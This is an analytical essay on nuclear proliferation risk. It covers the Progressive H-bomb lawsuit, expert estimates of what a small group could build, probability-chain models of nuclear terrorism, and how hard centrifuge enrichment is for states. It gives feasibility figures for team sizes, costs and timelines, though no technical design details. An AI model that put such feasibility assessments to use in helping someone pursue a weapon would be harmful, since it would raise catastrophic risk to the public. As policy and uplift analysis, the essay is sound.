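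The story of Phillips's paper grew as others retold it. Time reported that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. IFLScience wrote that the FBI confiscated the paper. Historians have found no evidence that the FBI or anyone else in the government seized it. Someone from the Pakistani embassy did ask for the design in early 1977, and Phillips refused and went to the FBI. The false claim of a seizure matters because it suggests that government experts had examined the design and found it dangerous.

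### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, did get a response from government experts. He used published sources and interviews to put together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was oppressive and didn't work. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources, and the government never alleged that he had seen or stolen anything secret.

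On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that portion so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

The government's lawyers argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret from the moment it was created, even if parts of it were Morland's original work. They also argued, according to Judge Robert Warren's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), that the government could classify public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country.

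Government lawyers had been less sure of the first argument in the 1960s. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts how, after some private companies began researching uranium enrichment, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, drafted a rule for Restricted Data that private companies produced themselves. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told the Commission that the Justice Department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered such information. The Commission revised the rule for several years but never issued it.

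Warren first stopped publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to an irreversible nuclear war. This reasoning gives great weight to even a small chance of catastrophe, so the case for the injunction depends heavily on how much the article would have raised that chance.

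He had little to go on there except the sworn opinions of experts, who disagreed. He considered appointing his own panel but decided it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts". He then gave the two sides a few hours to accept mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer, and issued the injunction when they did not both agree.

### Why the government dropped the case

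On 27 August a Californian computer programmer, Charles Hansen, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The government got a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that seemed about to print it. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which wasn't on the government's list of recipients, printed the letter. On 17 September the Justice Department dropped its case against *The Progressive* because the information it was trying to protect had been published. A federal appeals court had heard the case four days earlier but never ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

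*The Progressive* published the article in November. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, a chapter in a media textbook, notes that neither Morland's article nor the others published at the time contained precise details on how to design a weapon. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* overstates what Morland's article contained by describing it as an article about how to construct and detonate a hydrogen bomb. Warren had thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists.

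By the time Hansen wrote his letter, he could read about the lawsuit and the public statements that government experts had filed about Morland's article, so the letter is not an independent second success by an amateur. In one of those statements, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore that Morland's information correctly described, in general, the basic principles of the weapon. Morland therefore received official confirmation, which Phillips never got, but only of an explanation and not of a design that anyone could build.

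That confirmation was itself a leak, because readers without the training to judge such an article can take a lawsuit as a sign that it is right. An appeals court had made a similar point in a 1975 case about a book on the CIA, saying that readers doubt a report from an unknown source but believe an official who is in a position to know. Officials normally refuse to comment on such articles, and the House Committee on Government Operations listed among its unanswered questions why they had abandoned this policy and authenticated Morland's work by trying to suppress it.

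At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the Atomic Energy Act did not suppress the information. When he suggested that the threat of the law mattered more than the law itself, an Energy Department lawyer answered, "That may very well be true in this case". The department still told Congress that June that the Act had served as an "effective legal mechanism". The injunction delayed The Progressive's article by about six months, but it also made the article famous.

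### Does compiling public facts add danger?

The two sides disagreed about whether the facts were public, so the case did not test this question on its own. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb and won a Nobel Prize in physics, swore for the government that the article's design concepts were not in the public literature. Warren agreed that some of them weren't. If Bethe and Warren were right, Morland had worked out something new. The argument about compilation matters for the rest of Morland's article, and for any case in which every fact is public.

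The government argued that finding the facts is only part of the work, because somebody also has to recognise which ones matter, discard the wrong ones and see how the rest fit together. Warren thought that Morland had needed expertise to do this, and that his article could let a medium-sized country skip dead ends. He cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had overlooked a feature of the chain reaction that now seems elementary. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. The Livermore designers had likewise found that knowing what to ask was a major part of their problem. Readers who lack this kind of judgement can get some of it from a good compilation.

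The magazine's lawyers answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They relied on the case of Edmund Heine, who had gathered facts about the American aircraft industry from magazines, books, factory employees and the New York World's Fair to write reports for Germany. An appeals court held in 1945 that this was not espionage, because anyone willing to find and sort the facts could have obtained them lawfully. The lawyers also argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague, because it gave citizens no fair notice of what was Restricted Data and what the government had declassified.

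Courts have also ruled the other way. In a 1978 case about files on the murder of Martin Luther King, a researcher claimed that names the government had deleted were public because he could work out many of them. The judge disagreed, reasoning that information doesn't become public just because an expert can piece it together.

Secrecy can't fully prevent this kind of inference. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known nuclear scientists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He deduced that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb. He could draw that conclusion from the missing papers only because he already knew the field.

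This suggests that the value of a compilation depends on the reader. A country with good physicists could probably do the compiling itself, so a finished compilation would save it some time but give it no new ability. A country with neither physicists nor heavy industry could not use the result. A country between these two would gain the most, and this is roughly the medium-sized country that Warren had in mind. As evidence that the information was hard to get, he pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. But a country needs an atomic bomb first, and only six countries had openly tested one by then. Five of those six had gone on to the hydrogen bomb, so secrecy about this step does not seem to have held many countries back.

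Neither side measured how much the article would have helped anyone. In principle, an experimenter could have run an uplift trial by giving two groups of physicists the same library, giving only one group the article, and comparing how far each had got after a year. In the United States, the results would probably have been secret too.

The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, warned in 1979 that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. It has since arisen over AI models. A developer that says its model only repeats public information is making the magazine's argument. Even if the claim is true, the uplift remains unknown, because it depends on how much better people do with the model than with the same sources alone.

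Unlike Morland's article, an AI model can answer follow-up questions, so it may help a user who doesn't know what to ask. But it can also mix false statements with true ones, and its user has no official such as the Secretary of Defense to confirm which are correct.

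## Expert estimates of what a small group could build

Governments cannot give amateurs fissile material to test whether they could build a bomb, so the closest substitute is the judgement of people who have designed nuclear weapons. Most later claims about what terrorists could do with stolen material are based on two assessments by such people, from 1977 and 1987.

### What the weapon designers thought

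Three US senators asked for the first assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977). J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos chaired its five-man task force on weapons, which included Robert Selden, one of the three designers in the earlier Livermore test, and Theodore Taylor, who had inspired both student projects. According to Bunn and Wier's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), the task force drew on all the relevant classified information of the time, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind its published conclusions.

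The task force considered two kinds of builder and assumed that both already had the fissile material. A state that wanted a reliable weapon without testing it would need more than a dozen very competent people with experience in several fields, plus technicians and laboratories. The work would take about two years and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Success would depend more on the particular people than on the country's technology. According to the chapter, "geniuses are not needed", but the team would have to be able to make correct judgements on its own.

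A small group would need at least one person who could search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and a "jack-of-all-trades technician". With a fraction of a million dollars and no access to secrets, such a group "could possibly" design and build a crude device.

The two estimates differ so much partly because the task force required much less of the small group. The state's weapon had to have a predictable and militarily useful yield, while the group's device only had to explode with much more force than an equal mass of ordinary explosive, even if its yield fell far short of the Hiroshima bomb's. The task force thought the group probably couldn't predict the yield, might produce a total failure, and might injure or kill its own members.

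It also says that building even a crude device would be at least as difficult as designing it. If so, the Livermore experiment and the student projects, which produced only paper designs, covered at most half of the difficulty a group would face after obtaining fissile material.

Mark and Taylor returned to the question with three other former weapon designers in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Mark, Taylor, Eyster and colleagues, 1987). They distinguished crude devices, based on the methods of 1945, from sophisticated ones, and concluded that a group with no experience of weapons work could build a crude device if it met several requirements. It would need at least three or four specialists, whose skills would be quite unlike those of people who carry out armed raids. This is an obstacle for a terrorist group, because the members who could steal the material probably could not use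 it.

The five designers thought terrorists could build a crude nuclear weapon, but that a sophisticated one was beyond any "fly-by-night terrorist group" without a state behind it. *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a set of University of Vermont debating notes, quotes the passage on sophisticated devices, but its title doesn't distinguish them from crude ones. Readers could easily conclude that the designers thought terrorists couldn't build any nuclear weapon.

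### How much weight the judgements can bear

In a formal elicitation of expert judgement, each expert gives a probability separately, and the organisers check the experts' accuracy on questions with known answers. The 1977 and 1987 groups instead agreed on shared wording. Bunn and Wier call the 1987 paper perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because it was "something of a negotiated statement by experts with a range of views". Negotiation tends to remove one person's eccentric opinions, but it also hides how far the experts disagreed and produces phrases like "could possibly", which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

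The designers were weapons experts who could say which skills a team needed. But they had no special knowledge of how often a terrorist group in hiding manages to recruit people with those skills and keep them working together for months.

The two assessments are also not independent, because Mark and Taylor worked on both. Later writers who say that study after study has reached the same conclusion are partly counting the same people twice.

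### The dispute after 2001

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, two Harvard researchers, argued that a capable and well-organised group with stolen nuclear material might well succeed in building a bomb, though a nuclear attack would be among the hardest a terrorist group could attempt. Critics such as Kamp had pointed out in 1998 that Iraq had failed to build a bomb despite its vast resources. Bunn and Wier replied that Iraq had spent its billions on producing the material, which a group with stolen material wouldn't have to do. They also said critics often had in mind a safe, reliable weapon that a missile could carry, whereas a terrorist group could settle for a far cruder one.

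Their reply to Kamp is good, but some of their supporting evidence is weak. They cite the Livermore design as workable, which nobody outside the government can confirm, and they repeat the story that the government classified Phillips's student paper.

They also describe a less familiar test, which began when Senator Joseph Biden asked the three US weapons laboratories whether terrorists with nuclear material could make a crude bomb. The laboratories said yes. A few months later, by Biden's account, they had built one, without the nuclear material, from parts that anyone could buy legally, and they brought it to a secure hearing room in the Senate. This is better evidence about parts than any paper design, but it is weak evidence of whether beginners could have done the same, because the builders were professionals with decades of classified experience.

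"The Bomb in the Backyard", a 2006 *Foreign Policy* article by Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, describes a hypothetical group of 19 technically trained people, divided into specialist teams, working for a year on an isolated ranch to build a nuclear bomb. SpaceWar's *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat* put the cost at $10 million, while Satellite Today (2006) put it at $5.4 million. Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, told the Senate that 19 people was probably more than some crude bombs would require.

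Estimates of the smallest team therefore range from two people to 19, partly because they use different definitions. Two and "three or four" are minimums for a team that might succeed, while 19 is the size of one fictional team that does. A scenario like this can show that a plan is coherent on paper, but its authors choose whether the team succeeds.

Sceptics focus on how many things have to go right. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist Mueller (2009) drew on the work of Michael Levi, a security analyst, to argue that people had greatly exaggerated the danger. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, credits Levi with showing that an attack requires 20 steps and that failure at any of them ends it. Each step might be possible, but the chance of completing all of them could be close to zero. This became policy advice in Washington, where the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons*, from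 its handbook for policymakers, calls the likelihood that terrorists will acquire a nuclear capacity "vanishingly low".

Both sides could cite the record of al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the two most capable groups known to have tried. Bunn and Wier found no sign that either had put together what it needed.

### Multiplying the steps

The sceptics' argument rests on a simple calculation. If an attack needs *n* steps, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of completing each one after completing those before it, the chance of completing them all is their product:

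*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

In Mueller's illustration, the group has an even chance of succeeding at each of 20 steps. Multiplying these chances gives 0.5²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the chance at each step were one in three, the product would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

The same formula explains why help with one step can matter much more than help with another. If an aid raises the chance of success at a step from *p* to *q*, it multiplies the overall chance by *q*/*p*. Raising the chance at a step from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1.25. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the overall chance by 10, even though the group still fails at that step half the time.

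The table applies this to four steps, with invented probabilities.

| Step | No help | Perfect help with design | Help with getting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Designing the device | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Building it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delivering it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole attack | 1.4% | 1.75% | 14% |

Aid can raise a step's probability of success, *p*, to 1 at most, so helping with that step can multiply the overall probability by at most 1/*p*. This limit is highest for the step with the lowest *p*, which is therefore the binding constraint. In the table, the limit is 20 for material and 1.25 for design.

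If all 20 steps have an even chance of success, as in Mueller's illustration, no step limits the overall chance more than any other. Making one step certain only doubles the overall chance, to about two in a million. An aid that raised every step from 0.5 to 0.6 would multiply it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A test that measures help with one step at a time would not detect this combined effect.

### Is material the binding constraint?

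Bunn and Wier quote a 1998 US Defense Department estimate that producing the material is 90% of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. The department noted that material production had taken more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget. But a step's share of the budget doesn't measure how likely it is to fail. The most expensive step may carry little risk of failure for a rich country, which only has to pay for it.

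For a state, the gap may also be smaller than that figure suggests. In 1977, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a small reactor and reprocessing plant, enough for one or two weapons a year, would cost several tens of millions of dollars, and that developing the weapon would cost a few tens of millions. Livermore's experiment had suggested a much larger gap, but it counted only the labour of three designers, while the Office's weapon estimate includes the laboratories, the non-nuclear testing and the building of the weapon.

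The case is much stronger for a small group, which can't realistically produce its own material. The 1977 assessment called it nearly impossible for such a group even to extract material from unreprocessed fuel from ordinary power reactors. The group would therefore have to steal material, buy it or receive it as a gift from a state.

Nobody has good data on how likely a small group is to steal or buy the material for a bomb. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium that the governments concerned had confirmed. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, found no real buyer in any of the known cases. He warned that this could be selection bias, because thieves who already have a buyer may be the ones who don't get caught. He also found no confirmed terrorist attack clearly meant to steal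 material from a nuclear site, which he found puzzling because some sites were poorly guarded.

The step most likely to stop a group also changes as its effort proceeds. Once the group has stolen enough material, the hardest remaining step is probably building the device or staying hidden long enough to do so. Expert advice that would barely have improved the group's chances just before the theft could then improve them a great deal.

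### Problems with the chain

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes success at the earlier steps. Estimating each of the 20 steps for a typical group gives too low an answer, because groups that complete the early steps are more likely than a typical group to complete the later ones.

Suppose one group in 100 is very good and has a 90% chance at every step, while the others have slightly less than 50%, so the average at each step is still one half. A very good group completes all 20 steps with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A group picked at random then has about a 1 in 820 chance of completing them all, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of that chance comes from the one very good group in 100.

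Groups can also try again. With three tries at each step, an even chance of success becomes 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of completing 20 such steps is about 7% instead of one in a million. The 7% is too high because some failures are final. A group can redo a wrong calculation, but it can't try again if the police have arrested its members or it has lost its only supply of material. Mueller's figure applies if every failure is final, and the 7% applies if a group can always recover from two failures at every step, so a realistic answer should lie between them.

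The most serious problem is that the analyst chooses the number of steps. An analyst who divides an attack into four stages and gives each an even chance of success gets an overall probability of 1 in 16. Dividing each stage into five steps and giving each step an even chance lowers the result to about one in a million, though the attack is the same. To keep the estimate consistent, the analyst would have to give each smaller step a probability of about 0.87. Analysts tend not to do this, because one half feels like a neutral guess for a step of any size. A short list can err in the other direction by leaving out obstacles.

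Repeated multiplication can also make an attack look inevitable. An NDU Press essay (2018) describes the investor Warren Buffett's argument that a 10% chance of nuclear terrorism every year for 50 years makes it almost certain. The arithmetic is right, since 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is 99.5%. But the 10% figure and its staying constant for 50 years are both assumptions, as are the even chances in Mueller's calculation.

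### Bunn's model

Bunn's model avoids some of these problems. It has only a few stages, and it allows for several groups, repeated attempts and four ways of getting the material: theft by outsiders, theft with an insider's help, the black market, and a gift from a state.

For his numerical example, Bunn assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year between them. He then multiplied the chance that a group would choose each of the four routes by the chance that the route would work, and added the results:

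0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.20

(The printed equation has 0.5 for the last number, but only 0.05 matches his list of inputs and his result.) A group that gets the material has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%, chance of success. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 3.4% in a year and 29% over a decade.

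Bunn called his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to substitute their own. The result depends heavily on them. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making a bomb from it cuts the ten-year figure to 8%. His estimate that each group has a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year allows for undetected attempts. Based on known attempts alone, he would have put that chance at 10 to 20%, which would lower the ten-year figure to between 11% and 21%.

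One of his policy examples also contains a mistake. He reports that a counterterrorism campaign that eliminated 20% of the groups and cut the others' chance of success by 40% would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk per attempt. The correct figure is about 15%, almost the same as the 14% he gets for better security at nuclear sites, so the example doesn't show that counterterrorism would reduce the risk more.

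The 29% matches the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 poll of security experts, which was 29.2% according to a passage reproduced by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024). Bunn said the match was a coincidence. According to that passage, the poll question was about an attack on the United States, whereas Bunn's model covers the whole world, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

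Help with design and construction matters more in his model than the usual description of material as the binding constraint suggests. Getting the material is still the step least likely to succeed, at 20%, but the chance of making the bomb is only 40%, so help that made success at that step certain could multiply the risk by 2.5. An aid that raised the 40% to 60% would raise the ten-year risk from 29% to about 41%. The same aid would also multiply Mueller's estimate of one in a million by 1.5, but the risk would still be negligible. How worrying such an aid is therefore depends mostly on the chances of success at the other steps, which a test of the aid doesn't measure.

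The historical record can't settle the argument yet. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since Bunn published his model. If his yearly risk of 3.4% had been right and constant, the chance of no attack in that time would have been about 50%. If the sceptics were right, it would have been close to 100%. The lack of an attack therefore favours the sceptics by a factor of about two, which is not enough to change the mind of anyone who started out fairly sure that Bunn was right.

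## What state programmes show: Iraq, Libya, South Africa and the centrifuge

The political scientist Jacques Hymans counts in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects states have launched since 1970 have definitively failed. Even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. These projects had government backing, and nuclear hardware and knowledge were spreading throughout the period. But the people running them also had to produce the material, make the parts, manage the staff and keep other governments from stopping them, all of which the Livermore designers could take for granted.

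### Libya, Iraq and South Africa

Libya bought foreign designs and equipment and still failed. It started with almost nothing, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, but the oil boom let it buy what it needed. Its best-known supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani technologist who had stolen gas centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, in the mid-1970s. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium a weapon needs from the rest. Each machine achieves only a little of this separation, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade.

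Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, picked Khan's network as the case in which foreign help was most likely to work, and explained why it mostly didn't. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole the plans, which were incomplete and inaccurate and left out the reasons for the original designers' choices. Some of the parts the buyers received were used or broken. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

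Libya was also slow to make its own parts, so it depended on shipments that other governments could follow. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They tracked one cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship intercepted in 2003. Libya then gave up the programme as part of a deal. Montgomery also questions how much Libya's leaders wanted a bomb, because they may have valued the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

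Iraq had scientists as well as money, and it got much further than Libya. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, a summary of a talk by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says Iraq "almost managed it", while Libya "did not come close". Other governments discovered the full extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. If the war stopped a programme that was close to success, Iraq's failure is weak evidence about whether its staff could have finished the job. Iraq is therefore an ambiguous case for critics who cite it as proof that even a rich state can't build a bomb.

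Montgomery notes that South Africa is the only state that truly possessed nuclear weapons and then disarmed. It succeeded with a small weapons team once it had its own enriched uranium. The team's job came to resemble that of the Livermore designers only after other people had solved the problem of producing that uranium, which matters for judging design exercises because the Livermore rules left that problem out.

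### Why well-funded programmes fail

Money doesn't explain why Iraq got so much further than Libya. In *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a review of Braut-Hegghammer's book, Asmussen points out that both programmes were well funded and had international help, including from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Braut-Hegghammer explains the failures by state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government with little capacity may be unable to set up an organisation that can run a large technical project, or to tell whether the people in charge are making progress. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she reconstructed both countries' nuclear history since the 1950s from archives and interviews. The interviews are valuable because few of the interviewees had spoken before, but a scientist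 from a failed programme has a reason to blame the government.

Hymans puts more of the blame on the rulers. He argues that scientists and engineers do good work when they can behave as professionals, but that rulers in developing countries often unintentionally undermine that professionalism and so thwart their own nuclear ambitions. If he is right, a ruler who badly wants the bomb may get it later than one who leaves the engineers alone.

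Montgomery cites research that has similar findings. Personalist regimes, where power rests with one leader rather than institutions, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Military regimes are an exception.

One weakness of the organisational account is that people who know a project failed will find bad management if they look for it, since every large project has some. Bad management can evidently slow a programme without stopping it. Pakistan got its weapons even though its plutonium and uranium programmes competed harmfully with each other and nobody supervised Khan closely.

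The other is that some governments never tried very hard. Montgomery thinks the lack of a clear motive helped keep Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea, and Brazil and Argentina from going beyond limited pursuit. Hymans uses Argentina as one of his main cases of relations between politicians and technical staff. The same programme can therefore be cited as evidence of mismanagement or of indifference, which are hard to tell apart from outside because an indifferent government also manages badly.

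### The argument from tacit knowledge

A well-managed team can still lack skills that no document contains. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh made the best-known argument about this. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Scientific work depends partly on knowledge that people carry with them and that words, equations and diagrams don't capture.
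2. The history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, together with what their designers remember, suggests that this is also true of weapons.
3. A new generation of designers has to get such knowledge from the existing one.
4. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it, the knowledge would disappear with the people who had it.
5. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them instead of copying them. In an "important (though qualified) sense", the weapons would have been uninvented.

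Most of the argument depends on the second step. The paper's popular summary in The Independent gives wartime Los Alamos as an example. The physicists at first thought that the difficulty lay in producing the material, not in turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

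This shows that the engineering was hard for the people who did it first, but not that it would be equally hard for people who came later, knew it could be done and had decades of published work on materials and explosives. A large staff can also be a sign of hurry, since the wartime laboratory was trying to save time rather than people.

The Livermore result also poses a problem for the argument. Weapon designers normally acquire much of their judgement by submitting their ideas to senior colleagues. The Livermore designers had no such contact and still produced a design that the laboratory accepted. But they worked only on paper, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that the exercise skipped the engineering that the Los Alamos physicists had underestimated.

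People who study disarmament later took up the claim about uninvention. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials, institutions and competences that make up a weapons complex. South Africa would be the natural place to test this, because its weapons team no longer has any weapons to work on, but nobody can learn how much skill the team has lost unless it tries to build them again.

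In Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders*, a researcher replying to a reader disagrees that a lack of tacit knowledge will keep determined states out. The researcher found that a driven state will find ways to get both the tacit and the explicit knowledge it needs. This is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's view. They say a newcomer would have to rediscover some things, and the researcher says a newcomer with enough drive would do so. They leave open how long this takes, which the history of the centrifuge helps to show.

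### Knowledge that arrived with one man

During the Second World War the United States tried centrifuges but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union later solved the problem with the help of German and Austrian prisoners of war. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes how one of those prisoners, the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, brought the solution to the United States after returning home. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a briefing, and the next year it hired him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia.

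He succeeded in a small laboratory within about two years, with a machine much simpler than anything under development in the United States or West Germany. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because he carried the knowledge with him when he moved.

But this knowledge did not stay with one person. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that the information needed to build basic centrifuges has long been public (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge allows for this. It covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), so some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down yet.

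### Kemp's case that basic centrifuges are easy

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the State Department, has made the strongest case that lack of skill no longer prevents proliferation. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could cover. If he is right, governments that rely on such controls are less protected than they think.

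His evidence is mainly historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He thinks technology was a real barrier at first, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry caught up. The state-of-the-art tools that a centrifuge builder needed in the 1950s are now commonplace.

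According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably now match. Jenkins counts 13 states out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help. Either way, the share is about two-thirds.

The teams could be very small. Australia's programme began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had between three and six researchers during its first three years. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Kemp put the plant's cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million. That is a tenth of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate for the cheapest open programme making about one bomb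 a year, but the Office was pricing a whole programme and Kemp only the enrichment plant, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

Earlier experience with centrifuges seems to have helped surprisingly little. Among the national programmes whose dates are known, those that had already worked on an older type of centrifuge developed the newer type only 0.3 months faster on average. The margin of error is about a year either way, so the real advantage could be several months. Still, if tacit skill were the main obstacle, experienced teams would probably have been clearly faster.

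If Jenkins describes the sample correctly, it includes only states that built enrichment facilities, so the two-thirds figure is the share of successful states that had no help. It doesn't measure how often unaided states succeed. Suppose 100 states had tried alone and 13 had managed it. The count would still be 13 out of 20, although the success rate would be only 13%. Nothing suggests there were nearly that many failures, but we can't rule them out from the count alone. The successes also include rich industrial countries such as Sweden and Italy, which are weak evidence of what a poor state could do.

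### Does foreign help slow a programme down?

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design from Khan's stolen plans. States that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average. Pakistan had also planned a simple machine of its own, but dropped it for the stolen design and had to change all its enrichment plans.

One lesson is that teams gain tacit knowledge by working things out for themselves, so a team that copies a drawing doesn't learn why the design looks as it does. Montgomery goes further and argues that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation overall. Khan's customers struggled with a difficult machine, and because they all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. Governments also tightened their export controls when they discovered Khan's network.

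The comparison isn't a fair test of foreign help, though, because states didn't receive it at random. Montgomery says that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong states need two years alone and 1.5 with help, while weak states need eight years alone and six with help. Help saves everyone a quarter of the time. But if only weak states ask for it, the states with help will average six years and those without it two, so help would appear to triple the time. Random assignment solves this problem in an uplift trial.

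Pakistan's plans were also for a more complicated machine, which partly explains why it took six years. The comparison is good evidence that having blueprints doesn't guarantee quick progress, but weak evidence that using them slows a programme down.

North Korea doesn't fit the pattern well. It chose a better centrifuge design than Libya and Iran did, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network didn't speed up its first weapon. But he accepts that the centrifuges have no doubt added to the country's stockpile since.

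Kemp and Montgomery both think that a simple home-made centrifuge is the quicker route. Kemp concludes that export controls can't stop a state that takes it. Montgomery points out that the states most eager for a bomb have tended not to take it, because they had little confidence in their own industry and hoped for a shortcut. The two therefore disagree about how governments will behave in future. The record of Khan's customers supports Montgomery, but a government that has studied their mistakes may not repeat them.

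Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and can add to the problems of a badly organised state. He concedes that running a research programme remains hard, and that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, seem to have held them back, which is close to Braut-Hegghammer's view. He proposes working on the reasons states want weapons, and notes that most countries able to build them have chosen not to.

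### An American trial of the material problem

Before Livermore had its young physicists try to design a bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission ran something like an Nth country experiment on making the nuclear material. In February 1960 three analysts at Union Carbide, a company that did nuclear work for the Commission, reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply material for a few weapons. They also warned that nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges connected together.

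The Commission then paid Union Carbide to find out. The Commission's staff had considered a larger programme costing $2 million a year, but its production division preferred a smaller project that would allow a "proper evaluation of the Nth power problem". According to the National Security Archive's summary of Kemp's history of the project, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component in-house and had a working cascade within 15 months.

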